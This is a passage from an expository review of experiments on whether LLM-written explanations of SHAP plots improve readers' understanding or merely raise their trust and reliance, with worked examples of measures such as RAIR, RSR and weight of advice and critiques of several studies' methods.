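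Averages have the same limitation. If the mean rating for wrong predictions rises from 3.4 to 3.9 after people read a text, their confidence in those predictions has moved in the wrong direction. But if the ratings for right predictions rise equally, the ratings can't show whether the text corrected general underconfidence or created general overconfidence.

Marusich and colleagues use "calibration" to mean a positive relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy, which is discrimination in the terms used here. A group could score very well on this measure and still be far too confident about everything.

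### What the reader would have decided alone

The overreliance rate counts every wrong prediction that a reader accepts, even when the reader would have made the same mistake without the model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that such cases differ ethically from those where an AI system leads someone to abandon a correct answer. They therefore ask people to decide before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases where the first decision differs from the advice.

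This gives two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that people accept, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harmful ones that they resist. With two possible answers, they are

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong first decision to correct advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first decision and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a correct first decision and wrong advice}}$$

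Suppose that readers in the invented experiment first decided on their own and got 67 of the 100 borrowers right. Suppose also that they never dropped an answer that the model agreed with. The totals from before could then break down like this:

| Prediction | First decision | Cases | Plot readers accept | Text readers accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as the model | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Right | Different | 21 | 7 | 14 |
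| Wrong | Same as the model | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Different | 18 | 3 | 9 |

RAIR doubles from 33% for the plot to 67% for the text, while RSR falls from 83% to 50%. The model led the plot readers into only three of their 15 wrong acceptances, so they look much less gullible than their overreliance rate of 50% suggested. They look stubborn, because they took only a third of the useful corrections. Their rates are also quite realistic, since people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed took 34% of the useful corrections and resisted 80% of the harmful ones.

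RAIR and RSR leave out the 12 cases in which reader and model made the same mistake. A fluent text might make people much more confident in such a mistake without changing either measure. Only a question about confidence would detect this. He et al., who use both measures, also asked people how confident they were in each decision.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by these terms. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed set of measures. Thirteen of the experiments reported overreliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. The review defines overreliance as the number of correct first decisions that people abandoned, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. For the table above, that gives 8% for the plot (3 of 39) and 23% for the text (9 of 39). The definition used here gives 50% and 70% for the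 same behaviour, so overreliance figures from two papers may not be comparable.

For predictions that are numbers, such as an electricity forecast, accepting and rejecting are too crude. Weight of advice measures how far people move towards the model:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

If people never move away from the advice or past it, a weight of advice of 0 means that they ignored it and 1 means that they adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down.) Suppose someone guessed that the French household would use 200 kilowatt-hours in that week of November 2009, saw the model's forecast of about 175, and changed the guess to 190. The weight of advice is 10/25, or 0.4. The household actually used 208, so the reader's error grew from 8 to 18. Like a trust rating, weight of advice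 can't show whether the model's influence was warranted.

### Trust ratings and behaviour come apart

Most of these measures need predictions with known outcomes, and some need two decisions per case. A trust questionnaire is much easier to use, and it might be good enough if people who report more trust also rely more on the model. In principle, though, trust and reliance can differ. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

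*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) measured how closely people's stated trust in an AI is related to their reliance on it. 298 participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student, and 11 of the 15 were right. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, which listed and highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. About half, spread across both groups, had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Everyone then answered a questionnaire about how reliable and competent the system seemed.

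Trust scores correlated at only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement. Among people who made their own decision first, trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs. The two behavioural measures, agreement and switching, correlated at 0.70.

Some of this weakness may come from the measurements. Fifteen decisions give only a rough idea of how much someone relies on an AI, and rough measurements lower correlations. People can also agree with the AI because they reached the same answer themselves, which has little to do with trust. But the experimental changes also affected trust and behaviour differently, which is harder to explain by noise. Having to decide first multiplied the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 1.6 but had no direct effect on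 reported trust. Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale when people decided first, and lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 when they saw the prediction straight away. Spillner and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance in either case. People who felt they knew more about the subject trusted the AI more but didn't follow it more.

The explanations in this experiment were highlighted facts, with no SHAP values or LLM text, so the results are evidence about the measures but provide little evidence about plots or prose. RAIR and RSR both require people to decide before they see the prediction. In this experiment, that step made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, whereas Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that it made them less likely to. An experiment that uses these measures may therefore not reflect how a loan officer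 behaves when the prediction is on the screen from the start.

In a 2023 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw suggestions from an AI that was right half the time. Some also read an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Those who read these baseless explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, but they reported more trust in it. This is weak evidence, because only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any suggestions, with 70% correct against 63%, so its members may have had more reason to keep their answers. The experiment also didn't compare the explanations with a plot.

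Trust ratings are still related to how people use AI explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people with higher trust were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They also used its written explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less often (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If readers of written explanations of SHAP plots behave the same way, those who trust the text most will be the least likely to compare it with the plot, even when both are on the screen.

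## Whether readers understand the text better than the plot

If readers are right to trust written explanations more than SHAP plots, they should also understand the text better. Before researchers used LLMs to explain SHAP output, studies found that both newcomers and data scientists misread it while feeling fairly sure they understood it. In most comparisons of plots with LLM text, researchers only ask readers which feels clearer. Martens and colleagues also marked readers' answers in a survey of 68 people, so the evidence on understanding depends heavily on what they asked.

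### How people misread SHAP values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people reading SHAP values. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending site and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's predicted risk of default. Red shading marked feature values that raised the risk above the base value of 32%, and blue shading marked those that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed details, such as that having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load more requests, or make up a borrower and see what the model predicted. This interface offered more help than a standard SHAP plot, and the model had only seven features.

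Forty people took part under a researcher's supervision, and another 107 took part online unsupervised. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had rated their understanding of zippers and can openers.

| Stage | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
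| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people had to predict the model's output. In six questions they chose one of five ranges for a new borrower's risk, and in two they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers out of eight on average. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little about the model.

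The SHAP values made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any. That drop is weak evidence of an illusion of understanding, since most people would lower their rating on learning that they had got five or six answers out of eight wrong. The supervised group's ratings are stronger evidence, because they fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when people tried to explain the model in writing, before anyone had marked their work. The online group's ratings barely changed at that stage. People in that group had spent less than four minutes exploring the table, compared with almost ten for the supervised group, and they were surer of their test answers despite making larger errors.

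Every participant saw SHAP values before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the values helped. But six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where people go wrong. They remembered a few striking cases as rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and some missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. It isn't obvious that prose would fix this, since readers could easily turn an LLM's text about one rural, self-employed applicant into another such rule.

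Even experts can be overconfident about what these charts show. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) built six common problems into an income-prediction task and watched 11 data scientists work through it. Some used SHAP, and others used charts from a generalized additive model (GAM), a model simple enough to plot directly. One problem was that the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One SHAP user ran a statistical check on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

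Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant on a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, and the SHAP users made more mistakes in reading the charts.

Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features looked like the most important ones. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but they found the explanations about as reasonable. One of them improvised a story from the rearranged SHAP charts, describing a college-educated, married person with a full-time private-sector job, whose high income "makes actual sense".

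Some of the information in a SHAP plot is easier to understand. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) gave 438 people, mostly newcomers to machine learning, a short tutorial and then showed them loan decisions in one of six visual formats. They asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards a yes or a no. Waterfall and force plots scored 39.7 and 38.7 on average, close to the best format's 41.2 and well above the worst format's 23.0. The plots were short, though, because the model had only five features.

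People also have some idea of how well they understand a chart. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.33 with their scores. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, confidence in understanding the charts correlated at 0.49 with accuracy. With correlations of this size, many people still feel that they understand a chart when they don't. The same could be true of text, so a reader's feeling that a text is clear is limited evidence that they understood it.

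### What readers say about the text

Much of the evidence for written explanations consists of such feelings. In their second survey, Martens and colleagues showed 66 lay readers GPT-4's stories about two predictions each, along with the features and whether each prediction had been correct. Readers found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases. In their third survey, 36 data scientists judged the same kind of story alongside a SHAP force plot and the SHAP values, answering once for themselves and once for a general audience. The table gives the share in each case who agreed with a statement in favour of the stories.

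| Statement | Lay readers | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Likely to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The lay readers compared their confidence "with the narratives" to their confidence without them. They had seen no plot, so they had to imagine having no narrative, and many probably imagined a prediction with no explanation. Their 79.7% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether text works better than a SHAP plot.

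The gap between 79.7% and 38.9% could reflect expertise or what was on the screen, because the two groups differed in both. Data scientists may already be able to read the plot, so the text adds less for them. Six of them said that the story mostly repeated what they could see, while five complained that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts. But lay readers might also have been less impressed by the story if they had seen a force plot. And given the results of Kaur and colleagues, a data scientist's feeling that the plot was enough is not strong evidence that they understood it.

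Data scientists were much more optimistic about other people. Over 90% thought stories would make a general audience more confident in their understanding, a higher share than among lay readers themselves. Experts consulted for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, made similar guesses. Some found the SHAP plot confusing themselves, and one thought plain text would probably be easier for the average consumer. These are reasonable expectations from people who have seen others struggle with charts, but they aren't tests of whether a general audience would understand the text.

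Some studies compare ratings of text and plots directly. For *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 379 valid questionnaires about predicted house prices. Respondents rated SHAP plots and "data stories", which combined SHAP plots with text from a fixed template and a conclusion by an LLM. About three-quarters agreed that the stories were easy to understand, and roughly two-thirds said the same of the plots alone, a difference of around ten percentage points. Readers in other studies, however, made many mistakes with SHAP output. Truss and colleagues also found that adding an LLM's text to a plot raised perceived understanding, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Both results are based on readers' own ratings, not on a test with correct answers.

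People may form such opinions quickly. In Martens and colleagues' first survey, which used images instead of SHAP values, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why an AI had misclassified a picture and then compared them with GPT-4's. Writing an explanation took 68 seconds on average, and judging GPT-4's took five. The researchers count this as a gain in speed, but five seconds is about enough time to read a sentence or two, which leaves almost none for checking them.

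### The survey that marked readers' answers

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues comes much closer to comparing how well readers understand the text and the plot. Its 68 lay readers played bank employees looking at a model's assessments of loan applicants. They answered four questions twice, once from a SHAP plot and once from GPT-4's story. The table shows how many answered each question correctly or, for the credit decision, how many made the same decision as the model.

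| Task | Story | SHAP plot | Difference in points | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 | below 0.001 |
| Say how changing two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 | 0.029 |
| Pick the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 | 0.237 |
| Make a credit decision | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 | 0.500 |

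Martens and colleagues conclude that stories help people understand the model's decisions. Story readers did much better than plot readers on the question about summaries. If that question had three options, the plot readers did no better than guessing. But GPT-4 had to end each story with a summary, so story readers could look for the option closest to the last sentences, while plot readers had to combine the bars into a summary themselves. Being spared that work is a benefit, and it may be what a busy loan officer wants. However, the question measures how well people recognise a summary they have just read more than how well they understand the model.

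When participants had to match a statement to the story or plot, however, the difference between story readers and plot readers was small and not statistically significant. Perhaps these statements concerned details that are just as easy to find in a plot, such as which feature had the longest bar. If so, the results fit those of Kaufman and colleagues, whose participants read individual facts from SHAP plots fairly well. The text would then mainly help readers put the facts together.

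The question about changing two features is the best test of understanding, because the story didn't contain the answer. Someone who knows how the model treats savings should be able to predict the effect of more savings. Story readers scored 16 points higher than plot readers on this question, but the p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which only checks for an advantage for stories. A two-sided test, which also checks for an advantage for plots, would roughly double it to 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Readers could also answer correctly without understanding the model, since most people expect more savings to help a loan application. SHAP values for one applicant don't show what the model would do with different inputs, so both groups had to rely partly on such expectations. A story about someone in financial trouble may bring those expectations to mind more readily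 than a plot does.

Another problem is that each of the eight questions was about a different applicant, so every row of the table compares a story about one person with a plot about another. One applicant may have had a single obvious weakness, while the other had a mix of good and bad features that was hard to summarise. Such differences could explain part of the 50-point gap, though probably not all of it, and they could explain all of a 16-point gap. The usual solution is to give half of the readers a story about one applicant and a plot about another, and to swap the formats for the rest. Martens and colleagues don't describe doing this.

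The stories also differed from the plots in content. GPT-4 was told to cover only the most important of the 20 features, so it left out much of what a complete SHAP plot would show. A plot with five bars and clear labels might have done much better than 33.8%. To measure the effect of the prose itself, researchers would have to limit the plot to the same features as the text.

Martens and colleagues also asked these readers to compare the formats. For confidence in understanding, 79.4% chose stories over plots, nearly the same share as in the second survey, but this time the readers had seen SHAP plots. They also gave more correct answers with stories, so at least some of that extra confidence was probably warranted. Although 72.1% chose stories for speed, the readers took 10.6% longer to answer with stories than with plots. They may have felt faster because the stories were easier to read,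 and that ease could also inflate people's sense of understanding.

Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time readers spent on stories was worthwhile, because people who spent longer on a story gave more correct answers. The effect was tiny. An extra minute was associated with about 4% more correct answers, which would raise 65 correct answers out of 100 to about 67. The estimate for plots was almost the same size but not statistically significant, so there is no sign that extra time helped more with stories than with plots. Readers were also slightly less confident in their answers the longer they spent on a plot, which the researchers take as a sign that plots may confuse people. But it is equally possible that people spend longer on a plot when it has already confused them.

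The survey collected readers' confidence in each answer, so it could have shown whether story readers were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Martens and colleagues report only how confidence changed with time, so we can't tell readers who confidently picked the wrong summary from those who guessed.

Participants were also never asked whether a prediction was right. The closest measure is the credit decision, which shows how often they agreed with the model. The rate was 44.1% for both formats, but with 68 answers each, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 17 percentage points in either direction. The question also stated that the bank accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness, so someone could follow the model's assessment that an applicant was a good risk and still turn the applicant down for not being good enough. The agreement rate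 is therefore weak evidence of how much participants relied on the model, and it can't show whether they relied on it too much.

### Text that no LLM wrote

LLM stories might help readers because they use words instead of bars, cover fewer features, and include a summary and a storyline. An experiment with much plainer text separates out the effect of the words. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained the predictions of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They compared a chart of SHAP values, a chart from a simpler method called Occlusion-1, and a list of sentences with the same Occlusion-1 numbers.

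Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves everything else alone and records how much the prediction changes:

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its baseline})$$

In the earlier two-feature loan example, taking away the permanent job lowers the output from 0.70 to 0.40, so the job gets 0.30 instead of its SHAP value of 0.25. Savings get 0.20 instead of 0.15. These numbers no longer add up to the total rise of 0.40, but each is easy to interpret. The job's 0.30 means that the predicted chance of approval would be 30 percentage points lower without the job.

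Rago and colleagues wrote sentences for Occlusion-1 and not for SHAP because they couldn't see how to put SHAP's averaging into text that was both faithful and manageable. They thought a simplified version might misrepresent SHAP and make the comparison unfair. LLMs make this kind of simplification when they write that a job "raised the chance by 25 points". Because the experiment left such sentences out, it can't show how people would understand them, only whether people respond differently to the same numbers in a chart and in sentences.

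For one patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the list gave the effects of six features, including a 30.793% increase in risk from having difficulty swallowing compared with not having it. All three formats came with a short note on how to read them, so the charts also included some text. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it.

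Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.55 for the list and 5.49 for the chart with the same numbers. The estimated difference was 1.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.94. Medical students gave almost equal ratings, 6.73 for the list and 6.81 for the chart. Neither group's trust in the explanation differed significantly between these two formats.

So even a plain list, with no story and no LLM, can make the public feel that they understand more. This effect may explain some of the preference for written explanations in other studies. The difference between the public and the medical students also resembles the one between lay readers and data scientists in the surveys by Martens and colleagues, although medical students aren't experts in machine learning.

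Whether people understood the list better than the chart is unknown. Rago and colleagues tested comprehension by asking people to choose, from four options, the right description of what a feature's percentage meant. But they combined the results for the Occlusion-1 list and chart because they considered format irrelevant to the definition. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students had correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients they saw. Like many of the data scientists surveyed by Kaur and colleagues, most of these readers didn't know what the numbers meant. In the example above, the six effects in the list add up to more than 100 percentage points for a patient whose total risk was 31.9%. This is normal for Occlusion-1, but it would puzzle anyone who read each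 number as a share of the risk.

Other research gives mixed results on whether words help. Rago and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert in which lay users preferred visual explanations to text but misinterpreted them more often. That result favors text, and it suggests that people's preferences can be a poor guide to what they understand. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which tested explanations of recommendations for groups and did not involve SHAP, found no significant differences between text, text with graphs and no explanation, either in people's test scores or in their own ratings of their understanding. The loan experiment by He and colleagues did include SHAP, and it found that people understood the features less well when an LLM ran the conversation.

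## Whether higher trust ratings reflect better understanding

Readers who say a written explanation is clearer than a plot often say they also trust the model more. If they trust it more because they now understand how it works, some of that trust may be justified. Truss and colleagues examined this link by asking people to rate their own understanding and trust for the same seven plots, including two SHAP plots, with and without an LLM's text. Their results come close to a comparison of plots with and without text, but they do not test overconfidence because the study recorded only these self-ratings.

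### Seven plots, rated twice

Truss and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analyses, then recruited 128 people online in August 2026. Each participant saw the seven plots twice, once with GPT-5.6 Sol's text underneath and once without it. Half saw all seven plots without the text first, and the other half saw all seven with it first. In both rounds they also saw a description of the scenario, the origin of the data and the name of the plot type. After each plot they rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

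With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). Average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33). The changes varied widely between participants. The median participant's trust rose by 0.14, equivalent to rating one of the seven plots one point higher. Trust rose for 56% of participants, stayed the same for 23% and fell for 20%. When Truss and colleagues allowed the effect to vary by person, the interval for the average trust gain widened to 0.14 to 0.37.

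Ratings of understanding and trust both rose significantly for both SHAP plots when text was added. The beeswarm plot about manufacturing quality was the hardest of the seven charts to understand, and the text raised its understanding rating by 0.41 from 3.11. Gains averaged about 0.37 in understanding and 0.24 in trust across the other SHAP plot, which showed one patient's risk of death, and a similar LIME chart of heart attack risk. The trust question asks about the model's prediction, so it suits the patient's plot better than the beeswarm plot, where people were presumably judging the model in general.

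In October 2025, an earlier sample of 63 people saw the same plots with texts by GPT-4o. Their understanding rose by 0.43 and their trust by 0.30, so the results don't depend on one LLM or one group of participants.

Participants who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained more in their ratings of both trust and understanding, perhaps because they had more room to improve. However, 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly. That share is surprisingly high for an online sample, and some participants may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. Trust rose more among people who often used AI than among those who used it less. It also rose more among people with a master's degree or higher (0.42) than among everyone else (0.16). Neither group gained reliably more understanding. If trust rose only because understanding did, the groups that gained more trust should also have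 gained more understanding, so these results are a small hint that something else was involved. They come from exploratory analyses, and Truss and colleagues advise caution about the education result.

### Trust among people who had seen only one version

The first seven ratings can be compared separately because half of the participants had by then seen only plots and the other half only plots with text. The table shows the average ratings in each round. The second-round figures are approximate because they were calculated from the first-round and overall averages.

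| Group | Understanding, first round | Understanding, second round | Trust, first round | Trust, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots alone, then with text | 3.56 | 4.01 | 3.83 | 4.10 |
| With text, then plots alone | 3.91 | 3.66 | 3.92 | 3.69 |

In the first round, people with the text rated their understanding 0.35 points higher than people without it, the same difference as in the full analysis. But they rated their trust only 0.095 points higher (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32). In the second round, the difference in trust was about 0.41 points.

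The estimate fell from 0.256 to 0.095 in the first round, where it was no longer significant. Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to lower precision rather than a change in the estimate, but a difference of 0.256 would have been significant even with the first round's larger margin of error. They are right that the interval still includes 0.256, so the result isn't evidence that the text has no effect on trust. Among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, the first-round difference was 0.28 and just missed significance (p = 0.055). There is no strong reason to prefer this smaller group, because most of the failures were on one simple question that may have had a faulty answer key.

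Participants who first saw the plots with text gave the same models lower trust ratings once the text was removed, although the predictions had not changed. They may have felt that something was missing, or guessed what the researchers expected. A loan officer whose bank uses one format never compares the two, so the first-round ratings, given before participants had seen both versions, are probably a better guide to how that officer would respond. Those ratings leave the text's effect on trust uncertain.

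Much of participants' feeling of understanding seems to have depended on having the text in view. Those who began with the text had been told how to read each plot. When they saw the same plots again without it, they rated their understanding at 3.66, only 0.10 above people who had never read a text. Someone who had learned to read a beeswarm plot should still be able to read it a few minutes later. Perhaps participants had forgotten how, or were rating the bare plot against the version they had just seen.

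### How the mediation analysis works

Truss and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in understanding. For each participant, they calculated the difference between the average of the seven ratings with text and the average of the seven without, which gave a change in understanding, $\Delta U_i$, and a change in trust, $\Delta T_i$. The average change was 0.351 for understanding (*a*) and 0.255 for trust (*c*).

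They then fitted a line that predicts each person's change in trust from their change in understanding:

$$\Delta T_i = c' + b\,\Delta U_i + d\,(\bar U_i - \bar U) + e_i$$

The term with *d* adjusts for people who give high or low understanding ratings in general, and it made almost no difference here. The slope *b* was 0.682, so a participant whose understanding rose by one point more than another's would be expected to gain about 0.68 points more trust. The intercept *c′* is the expected change in trust for an average rater whose understanding didn't change. It was 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero.

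Averaging the equation over all participants splits the total increase in trust into two parts:

$$c = c' + a \times b = 0.016 + 0.351 \times 0.682 \approx 0.255$$

The product *a* × *b*, 0.239, is the indirect effect, and *c′* is the direct effect. Truss and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the indirect effect by recalculating it for 10,000 random draws of 128 participants from their sample, allowing repeats within each draw. The middle 95% of the results lay between 0.115 and 0.380. The GPT-4o sample gave similar figures, with an indirect effect of 0.254 and a direct effect of 0.045.

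The experiment does not establish that people trusted the model more because they understood it better. It randomized only the order in which people saw the two versions, not how well they understood the model, and *U* is a rating rather than a test score. Suppose that a polished text makes people feel better about everything on the page. Each person's understanding rating rises by some amount and their trust rating by 0.7 times that amount, even though they have learned nothing. The analysis would then give a slope of 0.7 and a direct effect of zero, which looks like perfect mediation.

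Trusting a model could also lead people to feel that they must have understood it. The published figures imply that changes in the trust and understanding ratings correlated at about 0.77. If the analysis put trust first, the same method would attribute roughly 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in rated understanding to trust.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the indirect effect doesn't prove causation and could reflect either real understanding or an illusion of it. They recommend that future evaluations also include comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

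Their results also show that people who found the texts more helpful didn't gain more in either rating. This counts against the idea that simply liking the text raised both ratings, and equally against the idea that they rose because the text helped.

Page times suggest that most participants only skimmed the text. The text for one plot, a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, was close to 200 words long and would take about 50 seconds to read at a typical speed of around 240 words a minute. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including looking at the image and answering two questions. Yet this text produced the largest gain in understanding of all seven, 0.53 points. On the two SHAP pages, the text added only one or two seconds to median times of 18.0 and 15.6 seconds.

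In the GPT-4o sample, by contrast, the median time nearly doubled, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, and the gains were only slightly larger. A reader who skims may still get the main point in a few seconds by finding the sentence that interprets the plot. But that is little time to learn how a model works, and under Petty and Cacioppo's theory we would expect such hurried readers to rely on cues.

### What the text added to the plot

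Some of the extra trust may also have come from favourable information that the plots didn't contain. Besides asking for accuracy improvements, the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to end with how the visualization helps real users, and gave better defect detection and fewer false positives as examples. But it also asked the model to present the visualization as support for human decisions and not as a step towards full automation, which could have made readers more careful.

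The circuit-board text ended with figures from the original study. With heatmaps, inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faultless boards) had risen from 88.6% to 96.3%, and the share of defects they found had risen from 82.0% to 93.0%. These figures measure how well people performed with heatmaps, not how accurate the model was, but readers could easily have taken them as a reason to trust the model's prediction. People who saw only the heatmap were not given these figures.

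Truss and colleagues checked whether information like this explained their results. Three of the texts included performance results, which were favourable in two and unfavourable in one. When the two texts with favourable results were excluded, the average gains fell to 0.31 for understanding and 0.21 for trust, but both remained significant.

The published averages also show which texts these were. The trust gains add up to about 1.79 points for all seven plots and 1.04 for the five without favourable texts, so the two plots with favourable texts account for 0.75. The circuit board contributed 0.40 of that, and only the beeswarm plot's gain matches the remaining 0.35. The same arithmetic shows that the unfavourable text was about predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The text for the SHAP beeswarm plot therefore included a favourable result, while the text for the patient's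 SHAP plot included no performance results. Trust in the patient's prediction still rose significantly. This is the best evidence in this experiment that text can raise trust in a SHAP plot without adding performance results, although it comes from people who saw both versions.

Trust rose most for the two plots with favourable results, the beeswarm plot and the heatmap, and least, by 0.14, for the one with an unfavourable result, the occupation plot. Readers' responses to the performance figures could explain this pattern, but understanding followed it too, and those figures don't explain how a model works. A better explanation may be that some plots had more room for improvement, because the beeswarm plot and the heatmap had the lowest understanding ratings without text, while the occupation plot had the highest ratings overall. The differences in gains across the seven plots were also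 small enough to be due to chance.

Other parts of the texts, such as the reading guide and the analogy, could also have raised the ratings, and a two-line caption by a person might have done the same. In the cancer-risk experiment by Rago and colleagues, the charts also came with a reading guide, but sentences based on Occlusion-1 still scored higher than a SHAP chart on perceived understanding and trust. An Occlusion-1 chart did not, so they suspected that people were responding to the text format. The sentences and the SHAP chart contained different numbers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it suggests that a reading guide doesn't fully explain the higher ratings.

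Truss and colleagues didn't vary whether the predictions were right, so the trust ratings in their experiment can't show whether the increase was warranted, whatever caused it.

### Surveys without a plot-only comparison

Many smaller studies also collect ratings, often from professionals, but give even less information about what caused the ratings. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 practicing cardiologists about a system that classifies heartbeats as normal or abnormal. An LLM receives the model's prediction, its confidence and the features with the largest SHAP values, and writes a short report with a clinical interpretation and a caution. The cardiologists reviewed reports for several heartbeats and answered five questions.

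| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The SHAP report increases trust | 11 of 12 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| Comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

Eleven cardiologists reported more trust, but the sample is so small that this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from 61.5% to 99.8%. A bigger problem is that the cardiologists saw the heart tracing, a SHAP waterfall plot and the LLM's text together. Nobody rated the plot alone, so the text may have added a lot to their trust or nothing. The model's stated confidence, which was 92% and 98% in the two published examples, could also have contributed.

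At least four cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust but did not agree that it gave them new clinical insights. The report may have helped them by showing that the model used the same signs they would. In one example, it attributed the prediction of an abnormal beat mainly to a very wide QRS complex (the part of the tracing produced when the heart's main chambers contract) and an inverted T-wave. A cardiologist can see both on the tracing and judge independently whether the beat is abnormal. Trust based on such a check is better founded than a loan officer's trust in a forecast that nobody can verify for years. Khalid and colleagues say that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence", but their survey didn't measure confidence in a diagnosis. They do describe the survey as formative feedback on perceived clarity, trust and usefulness, and say that it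 doesn't establish any effect on real diagnoses.

The wording of the trust question also matters. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects trust questions from many studies. Some are about how much people trust the model's prediction, while others are about whether the explanation adds to their trust. People have to imagine a comparison to answer the second kind, which Khalid and colleagues used, as they do with the confidence question that Martens and colleagues asked lay readers. The second kind also suggests which answer the researchers hope for.

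Trust ratings for an explanation are hard to interpret without ratings for the same output alone. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), healthcare professionals rated a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation produced no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding. Between 57% and 74% of answers about satisfaction and trust were already positive for the output alone. If the researchers had collected ratings only for the version with an explanation, they might have attributed that approval to the explanation.

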